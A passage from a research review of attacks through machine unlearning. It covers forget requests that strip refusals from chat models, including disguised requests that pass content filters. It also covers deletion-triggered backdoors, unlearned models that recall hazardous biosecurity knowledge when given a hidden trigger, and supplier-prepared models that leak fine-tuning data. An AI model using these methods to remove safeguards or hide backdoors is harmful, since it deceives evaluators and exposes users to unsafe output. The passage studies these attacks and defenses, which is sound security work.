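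Part of this recovery may not depend on which subjects overlap. Yoon and colleagues had shown that training on similarly worded questions about other people can revive forgotten names, and the repair stage trains on answers about other subjects. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found a related effect in networks that learn logical clauses, where further training on unrelated clauses mostly reversed the weight changes that had erased the target. Yoon and colleagues reduced this kind of recovery by rewording the forget questions in many ways before unlearning. A provider could combine this rewording with superposition-aware protection, but nobody appears to have tested the combination.

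The provider therefore has to decide how much deletion to give up. In a test on social groups, plain retraining on the damaged targets brought them to 0.883 and the requested subjects to 0.583, while the full defense brought them to 0.800 and 0.367. If the requested subject is a person with a legal right to deletion, even 0.367 may be too high, although that person has done nothing wrong and merely overlaps with someone on the provider's list.

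The list also protects some subjects better than others. In the experiments, it contained every subject in the attacked domain, so the targets were always on it. A real provider would probably list well-known brands, medical terms and social groups. A little-known person targeted by a proxy request would not be on the list, so the defense would neither flag nor repair the damage.

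## Attack tests that remove a model's refusals

A forget request can also target behavior, such as refusing harmful instructions. Refusals are text that the model generates, so an unlearning method can suppress them as it would suppress facts. If it succeeds, the model stops refusing but retains the information needed to comply.

### Why refusals are easy to suppress

Most refusals are short and alike. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 517 GPT-4o refusals in *Refusal Is Not an Option* and found only 56 different texts.

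A forget set made of refusals therefore repeats nearly the same answer many times. By the inner-product rule, the updates from hundreds of refusals add up and also affect refusals outside the forget set.

The opening words matter so much because safety training relies on them. Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base models and found that their predictions on harmful answers differed mostly in the first few tokens. The Llama-2-7B base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%.

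Suppressing those few words can therefore undo much of the safety training. Suppose that, after a harmful instruction, a model begins a refusal with probability 0.97, a helpful answer with 0.02 and anything else with 0.01. If gradient ascent (GA) lowers the probability of the refusal, at least two thirds of the lost probability moves to the helpful answer because of the squeezing effect. A retain set of encyclopedia text does little to prevent this because it contains almost no refusals.

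### Results on two small models

Song and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters). They assumed an attacker who could only query the model and did not know which unlearning method the provider used. The forget set contained about 500 refusals. They tested four unlearning methods: GA, negative preference optimization (NPO), task-vector subtraction, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which here trained the model to prefer Wikipedia text to the forget text.

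The table shows the percentage of replies to harmful instructions that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, marked as unsafe. HEx-PHI had 300 instructions and LLM-LAT had 4,948. Utility is the average score on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, trivia and fluency. The last column gives the probability of the forget text as a percentage of its original value.

| | Unsafe, HEx-PHI | Unsafe, LLM-LAT | Utility | Forget text |
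|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 7.3 | 2.8 | 55.3 | 100 |
| Llama, DPO | 61.3 | 56.8 | 54.6 | 9.3 |
| Llama, NPO | 67.0 | 52.6 | 53.9 | 8.0 |
| Llama, task vector | 32.0 | 14.5 | 55.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama, GA | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.8 | 2.8 |
| Phi, original | 5.0 | 0.4 | 59.4 | 100 |
| Phi, DPO | 77.3 | 77.4 | 57.6 | 0.4 |
| Phi, NPO | 75.7 | 72.7 | 58.5 | 0.3 |
| Phi, task vector | 25.0 | 5.7 | 57.0 | 9.6 |
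| Phi, GA | 35.0 | 25.0 | 59.1 | 0.4 |

On HEx-PHI, Llama's unsafe-response rate rose from 7.3% to between 32% and 67%. Utility fell by at most 1.4 points for Llama and 2.4 points for Phi. Song and colleagues also report the increases as multiples, up to 193.5 times for Phi with DPO. That multiple is large mainly because the original Phi gave only about 20 unsafe replies to the 4,948 instructions.

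All eight unlearned models would probably pass standard verification, because unlearning had made the forget text much less likely and had barely changed their benchmark scores.

When requests contained 50 texts instead of about 500, the unsafe-response rate still rose about fivefold on average across the methods other than GA. Processing malicious requests in batches with honest ones did not weaken the attack much. When honest texts outnumbered malicious ones ten to one, the average increase was still 6.2-fold.

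If a forget request openly consists of refusals, losing them is the requested result, not collateral forgetting. The provider's mistake is accepting the request, since the refusals are not the sender's personal data. Song and colleagues also disguised refusals as material that a provider would normally agree to remove, and more than nine in ten of the disguised texts passed the content filters they tried.

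### Broken text after gradient ascent

The scores for GA are harder to interpret because GA often left the model unable to write a readable reply to a harmful instruction. In one case, the model repeated the word "as" over and over, and Llama Guard marked the reply as unsafe.

Song and colleagues checked the unsafe replies by hand and found that 48.6% of those from Phi with GA were broken text. That share rose to between 81% and 95% with disguised requests. In the worst case, 67.7% of Phi's replies on HEx-PHI were unsafe, but 95.1% of the unsafe replies were broken. If that share applies to HEx-PHI, about 3% of all replies were both readable and unsafe, less than the original model's 5%. The researchers left such cases out when they compared harm scores.

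The text probably broke because GA has no stopping point and the forget set repeats the same few words hundreds of times. This happened even though Song and colleagues gave GA a learning rate between a seventh and a tenth of the one for DPO and NPO. They suggest that the model malfunctions when it needs the forgotten refusals to compose a reply. This would explain why Phi's utility stayed at 59.1, since ordinary benchmark questions rarely call for a refusal.

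Repeated requests caused a similar problem with task-vector subtraction. Llama's unsafe-response rate jumped after several small requests in a row, but by the seventh its utility had collapsed to 18.5, so the model had lost much of its general usefulness along with its refusals.

An automatic judge can label broken text as harmful if it mainly detects whether the model refused. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a yes-or-no judge that flagged between 61% and 70% of replies to harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, its score was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. Llama Guard, a different judge, may make different errors. A better grading scheme would separate broken text from harmful text, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does with one label for gibberish and another for gibberish that contains harmful content.

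### Screening requests for refusals

As a defense, Song and colleagues trained a small text classifier to recognize refusals in forget requests. The first version learned to distinguish the target model's refusals from Wikipedia summaries. It caught every undisguised refusal, but only about 70% of the hardest disguised ones. A second version, also trained on disguised examples, caught between 85% and 99% of each kind of disguised refusal. Its average recall, the share of malicious texts it caught, was 92.7%.

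The classifier still missed about 15% of some 500 texts, or nearly 80, that used the kind of disguise hardest to detect. Since 50 texts had been enough to raise the unsafe-response rate several times over, a provider that removed only the flagged texts and unlearned the rest might still damage the model's refusals. The missed texts may do less harm than average, though, if they are hard to detect because they contain less of the original refusal.

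It would be much safer to reject the whole request whenever the classifier flags any part of it. If the classifier caught each malicious text independently with 85% probability, a request with ten of them would go undetected about six times in a billion. An attacker could respond by spreading the texts over many accounts, but strict identity checks would make this harder.

Strict rejection could also block honest users. Song and colleagues report recall but not how often the classifier rejects honest requests. Personal letters and emails often contain sentences such as "I'm sorry, but I can't come", so the classifier might reject a request to remove private correspondence. The Wikipedia summaries used in training probably contain few such sentences. The researchers also did not test the classifier on requests designed to evade it.

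Another option is to repeat safety training after each unlearning run. Song and colleagues argue that this takes too much computation to do often, while deletion requests are urgent, so a provider may release an unlearned model before repairing it. Checking the model's refusals before release would take much less computation. In their experiments, 300 harmful instructions were enough to reveal a large change in every unlearned model. A provider could discard any update that changed the result of this check, whatever the forget request looked like.

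A provider that accepts only names would not face this attack.

### Removing refusals in one domain

Some developers want to remove certain refusals because, for example, a medical chatbot has to answer questions that a general assistant might decline. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) used NPO to remove a model's refusals in one domain and measured the effect on six others. The study involved no outside attacker, but its results show how far the loss of refusals can spread.

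The table shows the results of removing refusals about physical safety from Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The runs with retain data also included training on refusals from the other domains and on harmless instructions. The first six rows give refusal rates in percent. The bias row is read differently, as explained below.

| | Mistral: original | Unlearned | With retain data | Qwen: original | Unlearned | With retain data |
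|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety (target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 98.0 | 18.3 | 16.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 93.0 | 13.0 | 55.0 |
| Medical and legal | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| Privacy | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 32.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Sensitive content | 22.8 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 35.0 | 7.0 | 12.3 |
| Harmless prompts | 42.0 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 51.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 |
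| Bias | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 100.0 | 62.0 | 70.0 |
| MMLU accuracy | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 70.2 |

Mistral ended up refusing fewer cybersecurity prompts than physical-safety prompts, although the attack targeted only physical safety. MMLU scores hardly changed, partly because Mushtaq and colleagues chose versions of the model whose accuracy on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%.

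The bias score is the percentage of answers that are unbiased, whether or not the model refuses. The questions describe an ambiguous situation, such as two people of different religions leaving the scene of a crime, and ask who is guilty. A good answer can point out that the text doesn't say who is guilty. Mistral's score dropped from 96.5 to 39.5, so it gave biased answers to about 60% of these questions.

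Saying that the text doesn't give the answer is close to "I don't know", and models may produce both in a similar way to safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim et al., 2026) compared the internal change that leads a model to refuse a harmful question with the change that leads it to decline an unanswerable one. At the layer where the two changes were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. Unlearning that weakens what these changes have in common could make a model more likely to guess.

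The overlap is only partial. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) removed the internal direction linked to safety refusals, and those refusals nearly disappeared. But the model still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. This fits the uneven losses in the table, although neither study of internal states applied unlearning.

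Removing cybersecurity refusals had a narrower effect. Mistral's physical-safety refusals fell from 94% to 64%, but its bias score fell only from 96.5 to 94.5. Mushtaq and colleagues found that, before unlearning, Mistral represented cybersecurity most similarly to physical safety, while physical safety overlapped with all the other domains. Removing refusals in one domain may therefore weaken them most in the domains that overlap with it, but two removals are too few to test this well.

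Retain data fully restored Mistral's cybersecurity refusals but raised the bias score only to 56.5, which recovers 30% of the loss. The retain data may not be the main reason the bias score stayed low, because the score with retain data was 96.0 when the researchers instead removed the refusals by ordinary training on compliant answers.

Sometimes NPO changed only the form of a refusal. In an early attempt with LoRA, Qwen began to refuse in computer code. When asked whether to put a fork in a wall socket, it produced a web server's "403 Forbidden" message. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes related evidence that models use separable mechanisms to recognize harm and to refuse, so a model that has lost its refusals may still recognize a harmful request.

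### What refusal rates show about safety

A lower refusal rate can be an improvement if the model was refusing harmless requests. The original Qwen refused 51.5% of the harmless prompts, and the unlearned version refused 10.5%. To judge safety, a provider needs to know whether the model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) subtracted each model's refusal rate on harmless biology prompts from its rate on matched prompts about dangerous pathogens and toxins. Among 19 models, Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate.

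The same subtraction makes the results of Mushtaq and colleagues look worse. Mistral refused physical-safety prompts 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones before unlearning, but only 2 points more often afterwards. For Qwen, the difference fell from 46.5 points to 8. The comparison is rough because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, but it suggests that the models had almost stopped distinguishing between the two.

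A model that doesn't refuse does not always give the user dangerous help. When asked how to make a nail bomb, the unlearned Qwen model confused the weapon with nail polish remover. *SoSBench* (2025) distinguishes models that reply harmlessly because they withhold a dangerous answer from models that don't know the answer. A small model without refusals may do limited harm because it knows little. Yes-or-no scores also miss partial help, which Weidener and colleagues found in half of the 18 frontier models they compared on the riskiest prompts.

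Automatic grading adds further error. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) flagged 37.9% of safe replies as hazardous and missed 16.4% of hazardous ones, on prompts that were unusually hard to grade. If Llama Guard flagged safe answers that often, a model that answered every instruction harmlessly would score about 38%. Grading error could then explain most of Llama's 32% after task-vector subtraction, but not most of its 67% after NPO.

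### Newer and larger models

There is little evidence on whether forget requests remove refusals in large models. Song and colleagues also tried the attack on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Mushtaq and colleagues lacked the computing resources to test models with more than seven billion parameters. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, weakened refusals in 16 models of up to 72 billion parameters, but they did so by fine-tuning on harmless data, not by submitting forget requests. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of forget requests on a model newer than GPT-4o.

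Newer safety training could make the attack less effective. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely can. When a question has both legitimate and harmful uses, GPT-5 may answer in general terms and leave out the dangerous details. Such answers vary with the question, so they would be harder to suppress together than hundreds of nearly identical refusals. But GPT-5 still declines clearly malicious requests, and those refusals may be as uniform as before.

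Training can also extend safety beyond the opening words of a reply. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) made models suppress unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. A model trained this way might stay safe after unlearning removes its usual refusal phrases, but nobody appears to have tested this.

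## Attack tests that steer answers or plant triggers

Besides making answers worse or refusals less frequent, an attacker may try to make a model give a particular wrong answer, either on inputs chosen in advance or whenever a trigger appears. A model that gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present, but behaves normally otherwise, has a backdoor.

Research on unlearning and backdoors has mostly studied unlearning as a way to remove backdoors. *How Secure Is Forgetting?* (K. P., Nocera and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning and security, lists 32 papers. Nineteen deal with backdoors, and only six of those propose an attack.

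### Backdoors through deletion in image classifiers

Deleting training data can activate a backdoor that is already in the model. *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023) describes an attack in which a contributor of training data hides a backdoor with masking images, then asks the provider to delete those images over several requests, giving an ordinary reason such as privacy. The backdoor gradually appears as the provider deletes the images.

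More accurate unlearning would not prevent this backdoor, because a classifier retrained without the masking images would still learn it from the poisoned ones. The provider removes exactly what the request names, so the harm is not collateral forgetting.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Backdoor Attacks via Machine Unlearning* that deletion can also create a backdoor when every training image is genuine. Their attacker owns part of the training data and may request the deletion of any of it. The attacker searches jointly for a small set of images to delete and a faint trigger pattern, aiming for a model that still classifies ordinary images correctly but puts images with the pattern into a chosen class.

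In a second version, the attacker adds a faint pattern to a few training images of the chosen class before training and leaves their labels correct. The original model links the pattern to that class only weakly, and the deletions strengthen the link.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for an unlearning method that takes one gradient ascent (GA) step on the deleted images. Trigger success is the share of images from other classes, with the pattern added, that the model assigns to the chosen class. The last column gives this share when the attacker deletes the same number of images at random. All figures are percentages.

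| | Training data the attacker owns | Training data deleted | Accuracy | Trigger success | Trigger success, random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 10 | 2.1 | 87.1 | 72.3 | 1.8 |
| No poisoning | 30 | 3.5 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 2.0 |
| No poisoning | 50 | 4.1 | 78.9 | 92.3 | 1.7 |
| 1% poisoned | 10 | 1.6 | 86.1 | 58.4 | 31.2 |
| 1% poisoned | 30 | 4.1 | 81.2 | 73.9 | 24.1 |
| 1% poisoned | 50 | 3.9 | 79.4 | 86.3 | 26.7 |

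For the attack without poisoning, the comparison probably overstates the effect of the deletions, because the random baseline used a random pattern as well as random deletions. A faint pattern designed to cause errors can fool many classifiers without any unlearning, so part of the attack's success may come from the pattern alone.

The attack with poisoning is a fairer test because both conditions used the same pattern. It worked on 37.4% of images before unlearning. The chosen deletions raised this to between 58.4% and 86.3%, while random deletions lowered it. But accuracy on ordinary images, which started at about 91%, fell by as much as 12 points.

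This attack also beat random deletions against SISA, a method that splits the training data into parts, trains a model on each, and fully retrains the models affected by a deletion. The attacker had to know which parts contained the submitted images. The version of the attack without poisoning had success rates from 22.3% to 64.8% when the attacker could only query the classifier and prepared the attack on an imitation of it.

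The attack in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and P., 2025) also keeps the forget set free of any trigger. The attacker adds a nearly invisible pattern to some images of the target class and some of another class, again with correct labels. The two classes give the model conflicting evidence about the pattern, so it has little effect at first. The attacker then asks the provider to delete unaltered images of the other class. Once the model has forgotten them, nothing counteracts the link between the pattern and the target class.

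On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 28.3% of the time before unlearning and between 78.2% and 92.7% of the time afterwards, depending on which of five unlearning methods the provider used. With gradient ascent (GA), the rate was 78.6%. The attacker had to choose the poisoned images carefully. When Arazzi and colleagues chose them at random, the trigger already worked 86.3% of the time before unlearning, and unlearning did not increase that rate.

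The newer attack has a reported success rate of 83.3%, compared with 45.0% for the earlier attack. But the 45.0% figure matches what Liu and colleagues achieved by poisoning 0.5% of the training data, while the newer attack poisoned about 5%. The newer tests also used a weaker classifier, which scored only 70.8% on the retained CIFAR-10 images before unlearning.

Filtering the forget set cannot stop this attack, because the forget set contains only genuine images. Arazzi and colleagues therefore tried defenses against poisoned training data. Two that look for the trigger or for poisoned images left the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 at about 88%. A third, I-BAU, finds small changes that the model reacts to too strongly and trains the model to ignore them. It lowered the success rate only to 59.4%.

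An attacker may also want to hide the evidence. In *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, Song, Zhao and colleagues propose revocable backdoors, which use unlearning to avoid the lasting traces that earlier attacks leave in a model.

All of these attackers contribute training data, and in Liu and colleagues' experiments they own at least a tenth of it. No outsider owns a tenth of a large language model's training text. The threat is more realistic for a smaller model that a company trains on its customers' records, because one customer may have supplied a large share of them.

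### Steering the answers of reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an attacker can try to manipulate the reasoning as well as the answer. In *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make such models give a wrong answer with a rationale that seems to support it. In their example, a model classifies text as positive or negative. After the attack, it labeled a negative text positive and cited words such as "superior" as evidence. In a failed attempt, the answer changed but the reasoning still supported the correct answer, a mismatch that a careful reader would notice.

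The attacker can choose only which of the model's fine-tuning examples to delete. Choosing them is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimization is nested inside another. The inner optimization is the provider's unlearning run, which produces a different model for every forget set. The outer one is the attacker's search for the forget set whose model gives the desired wrong answers. Trying every set is infeasible because there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to pick ten examples from a thousand, and each would need its own unlearning run.

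Gradient matching avoids these runs by comparing the small parameter change that would make the wrong answers and their rationales more likely with the change that unlearning a given set of examples would cause. By the inner-product rule, a forget set helps the attacker most when the two changes point in the same direction.

The combination of forget examples matters as well as each example alone. Suppose the model had only two parameters and the attacker wanted to move them in the direction (1, 0). Unlearning one example would move them by (0.6, 0.8), and unlearning another would move them by (0.6, −0.8). Each move has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with the desired direction, but their sum, (1.2, 0), points exactly in that direction.

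To save computation, Chen and colleagues also used a simpler measure that ignores the length of the updates, scores each example separately and adds up the scores. This measure favors examples with large gradients, so the chosen deletions may change the model more than random ones do, regardless of direction. Both measures use the gradients of the original model, so they approximate a small update better than a long unlearning run.

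The main tests used two open reasoning models, Skywork-OR1-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned them on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, and then used GA to remove between 1% and 5% of the training examples. An attack on a target counted as successful only if the answer was wrong and GPT-5-mini judged the reasoning coherent with that answer. Chosen deletions worked better than random ones in every trial, and larger requests worked better than smaller ones.

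The success rate reached about three times the random baseline's in one setting, where the attacker also added an optimized string of tokens to a 5% request. This attack is stronger than choosing among genuine examples because the submitted text no longer matches the training data, but it may be easier to detect. Optimized strings often look like gibberish, so a filter for text with high prediction loss might catch them, although it largely missed the word "please" in the seeded requests.

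The threefold gain was also measured on only 20 targets per run, so each success adds five percentage points. The rate would triple if successes rose from two to six or from six to eighteen, but these would be very different threats.

Sentiment classification is easy to steer because there is only one wrong answer. If unlearning had made the model more likely to label any text positive, the attack would have succeeded on many negative targets without singling them out. The success rate covers only the targets, so it doesn't show whether the effect was specific to them or a general shift toward positive labels.

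Chen and colleagues also tested other tasks with different goals. On Star-1, a dataset of safety questions, they tried to damage the reasoning of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B while keeping its answers correct. With one unlearning method, ROUGE-L recall for the reasoning fell by 40% after a 2% request and by 70% after a 10% request, while the answers scored at least as well as before. On TOFU, Mistral-7B lost nearly all its recall on the targeted questions after unlearning with representation misdirection (RMU), compared with about 38% after random deletions. The TOFU result is evidence of targeted damage, not of steering, because the attacker did not choose what the model would answer instead.

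The attack's name is also misleading. Chen and colleagues call the version with unaltered training examples "exact", which normally describes unlearning equivalent to retraining. But they ran it with GA, two variants of GA with a retain term, and RMU, which are all approximate methods. The wrong answers might disappear if the provider retrained the model without those examples.

However, the choice of deletions can do harm even when the model is retrained. In *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) retrained an image classifier after worst-case requests. They deleted 9,000 of 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images, beginning with those that seemed to contribute most to accuracy. The retrained classifier scored 81.6%, compared with 83.2% after random deletions. When they recalculated the ranking as deletions proceeded, accuracy fell to 62.7%, so an attacker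 who can watch the model change between requests is much more dangerous. But the attack required deleting more than a third of the training data, and the experiment measured only lost accuracy.

A real attacker would rarely have the provider's model and fine-tuning data. In a black-box test, Chen and colleagues prepared a forget set using Twitter posts and one model, then used it against another model trained on SST-2. The transfer score was 0.94 from Skywork-OR1-7B to OpenReasoning-Nemotron-1.5B and 0.85 in the other direction. The researchers divided the results by the highest one, so these scores are not success rates. If the best attack had succeeded on 40% of its targets, a score of 0.94 would mean a success rate of about 38%.

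The forget set in this test also came from outside the target model's training data. A strict membership check would reject it, and retraining without it would leave the model unchanged, so any effect comes from the approximate unlearning method. When requests contain real training examples, the provider could limit how much one person may delete. Even the smallest request covered 1% of the fine-tuning set, far more than most individuals would contribute.

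### Models that forget until a trigger appears

A party that controls the unlearning run can do much more. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues built models that appear to have forgotten the material until a prompt contains a trigger. They applied the forget loss as usual, but also added the trigger to copies of some forget examples and trained the model to keep answering those correctly.

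The table shows results on MUSE for the book series and the news articles. The first two columns give scores for answers to questions about the removed text, and the last two show how closely the model's continuations of passages match the original wording. Higher scores mean the model recalls more. NPO is negative preference optimization.

| | Questions | Questions, with trigger | Verbatim | Verbatim, with trigger |
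|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, original model | 45.8 | 46.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Books, NPO | 23.9 | 23.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Books, NPO with backdoor | 24.4 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 90.7 |
| Books, RMU | 18.7 | 18.7 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Books, RMU with backdoor | 27.5 | 44.8 | 10.9 | 67.3 |
| News, original model | 63.7 | 63.7 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| News, NPO | 56.6 | 56.6 | 25.3 | 25.6 |
| News, NPO with backdoor | 51.8 | 58.9 | 0.8 | 40.7 |
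| News, RMU | 54.6 | 54.6 | 34.1 | 34.1 |
| News, RMU with backdoor | 42.1 | 43.7 | 22.7 | 33.6 |

The clearest case is NPO on the books. The backdoored model was almost indistinguishable from one unlearned without a backdoor until it was given the trigger. It then reproduced most of the text and answered questions better than the original model had, so the extra training probably taught it some new answers as well as preserving old ones.

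The attack largely failed with RMU on the news articles. The trigger raised the question score by only 1.6 points, and verbatim recall with the trigger was no higher than an honestly unlearned model's recall without it.

On WMDP's biosecurity questions, the backdoored RMU model scored 31.6% without the trigger and 58.1% with it, compared with about 67% for the original Zephyr-7B. The trigger raised the backdoored NPO model's score less, from 29.1% to 38.7%. The backdoored RMU model also lost some general knowledge, scoring 54.0% on MMLU, compared with 57.5% for a model unlearned without a backdoor. A buyer who had no such model for comparison would probably not notice the drop.

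Such a backdoor is hard to test for because a buyer does not know the trigger. Shang and colleagues recommend that evaluators test for recall under a range of triggers and that anyone who releases an unlearned model document those tests. They also found that the trigger depends heavily on one part of the model's attention mechanism. When they blocked that part in the NPO model for the books, verbatim recall with the trigger fell from 90.7 to 0.1, but the question score fell only from 55.5 to 40.8, and the model recalled somewhat more without the trigger. If the original weights are public, a buyer can avoid the problem by doing its own unlearning.

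An outside requester could not carry out this attack just by submitting text. The backdoor depends on training the model to answer correctly when the trigger appears, and that training is in the retain part of the objective, which the provider controls. Text in a forget request goes into the forget loss, which makes the answers less likely. Planted common words and accidental triggers likewise only make answers worse.

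A supplier can also use an unlearning loss to make an ordinary backdoor more precise. A poisoned training sentence contains many harmless words besides the trigger, and a model trained on few examples may link the attacker's label to those words too. In *Forget the Unneeded*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a loss meant to remove these false links, as well as terms that keep the model's behavior on clean text close to normal. With only 15 clean examples and their poisoned copies, the trigger worked on more than 99% of inputs to GPT-J-6B in six text classification tasks, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by at most 0.3 points. The attack involves no forget request, since the attacker uploads the altered model and waits for others to adopt it.

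### Whether a request can implant bias

A model has an implanted bias if its answers consistently shift for or against a party, product or group in the direction the attacker chose. A general loss of accuracy does not count. Neither do the wrong answers about social groups after proxy requests, because those answers were mostly nonsense and favored nobody.

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Fairness in Educational Data Mining*, attacked classifiers trained on student data with deletion requests chosen to increase measures of unfairness toward individuals or groups. The attacks made the classifiers less fair while preserving their accuracy.

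This is unlikely to happen by chance when deletions are spread evenly. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) compared unlearning methods on three datasets used in fairness research and found that uniform deletion hardly affected fairness, while the effect of uneven deletion depended on the method. Some of the effect may also reflect correct unlearning. If an attacker deleted the records of successful students from one group, a classifier retrained without them would also predict worse results for that group.

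No similar experiment on language models appears to have been published by December 2026, so there is no direct evidence that an outsider's forget request can give one a chosen political, commercial or social bias. The related evidence comes from people who control the unlearning method or from cases of unintended bias.

In the closest experiment, from *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's usual random direction with one linked to a concept, such as positive sentiment. They used this version to remove WMDP's biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then tested the models on film-review sentences, which are unrelated to the forget set.

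| | Negative reviews labeled positive | WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 13.3% | 54.4% | 58.4% |
| Zephyr-7B, random direction | 16.8% | 25.4% | 55.8% |
| Zephyr-7B, positive direction | 44.9% | 26.5% | 54.8% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 3.7% | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 5.6% | 25.5% | 55.9% |
| Mistral-7B, positive direction | 32.5% | 25.8% | 54.5% |

Standard checks would barely distinguish the two unlearned versions of each model, but one labeled many more negative reviews as positive. Steering in the opposite direction made Zephyr-7B label 26.5% of positive reviews as negative, up from 4.3%. Dang and colleagues also report shifts in truthfulness, refusals and stereotypes. A supplier could therefore sell a model as free of hazardous knowledge while slanting its judgments.

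But the target direction is a setting of the unlearning method and is not part of a forget request. Dang and colleagues did not test bias toward a brand or political party, and they caution that their results do not show that arbitrary concepts can be controlled. They recommend that providers document and review the target direction along with the forget and retain sets.

The bias that Mushtaq and colleagues observed after removing refusals about physical safety has a different cause. The models had probably lost safeguards that restrained existing stereotypes, and nobody had chosen the direction of the bias. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on toxic prompts about women also fell, from 100% to 71%. Ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers lowered this rate to 62% and Qwen's bias score to 34.5, both further than unlearning did, so the effect is not specific to unlearning.

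Developers also use unlearning to reduce stereotypes. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes a method that removes stereotypes while preserving their opposites, with safeguards to keep the bias from reversing. These safeguards suggest that a one-sided forget set might push a model's associations past neutral. This is only indirect evidence about adversarial requests, because here the developer chooses the text and the training objective.

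An outsider could plausibly do something similar. Suppose a model recommends one brand of phone with probability 0.6 and a rival with probability 0.3. Because of the squeezing effect, a request that suppressed the first brand's name in such answers would mostly raise the rival's probability. To demonstrate this attack, researchers would have to show that recommendations shifted toward the rival on questions outside the forget set, that accuracy stayed the same, and that an honest request that caused equal forgetting did not produce the same shift.

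## Attack tests with pretrained models prepared to leak private data

The supplier of a pretrained model can also use unlearning to expose other people's data. Companies often download a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own records, and public platforms let almost anyone upload one. *Forget to Flourish* (Rashid, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a supplier can prepare a model so that it leaks more of those records after fine-tuning. The attack needs no forget request, because the supplier runs the unlearning before the victim fine-tunes the model.

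### The order of events

The attacker downloads an ordinary pretrained model, runs unlearning on it and publishes the result. A victim then fine-tunes the published model on private data and lets outsiders query it. The attacker uses these queries either to tell whether a record was in the training data (membership inference) or to get the model to complete a record from its opening words (data extraction). Membership alone can be sensitive, because if a clinic trained a model only on its patients' files, finding that someone's file was in the training data reveals that they are a patient.

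Developers often reduce overfitting by training on slightly altered copies of each record as well as the original, so that the model depends less on exact wording. Rashid and colleagues instead insert, delete or swap some characters or words in records that the victim might use, then run gradient ascent (GA) on the altered copies. The published model therefore predicts such text badly. When the victim fine-tunes it on private data, the loss on those records falls further than it would in an untouched model. The loss on similar records outside the private data falls less, so the two groups become easier to tell apart.

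This may be partly because GA leaves a record with a low probability, so fine-tuning makes larger updates on it than it would in an untouched model. But the altered copies have to stay close to the real record. With altered characters, the attack worked best at 30% noise and got worse beyond that.

No victim would adopt a model that unlimited GA had ruined, so Rashid and colleagues set a bound:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_0; D'_c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta'; D^*) \le B.$$

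$D'_c$ is the set of altered copies, $D^*$ is 500 passages of ordinary Wikipedia text, and $B$ is the highest loss the attacker accepts on those passages.

### Membership inference

The tests used Llama2-7B and GPT-Neo 1.3B. One dataset consisted of 20,000 news abstracts, and the other mixed Wikipedia text with 1,000 samples of personal details such as addresses, phone numbers and passwords. For each dataset, the attacker had to sort 1,000 sequences by whether they were in the victim's training data, and half of them were.

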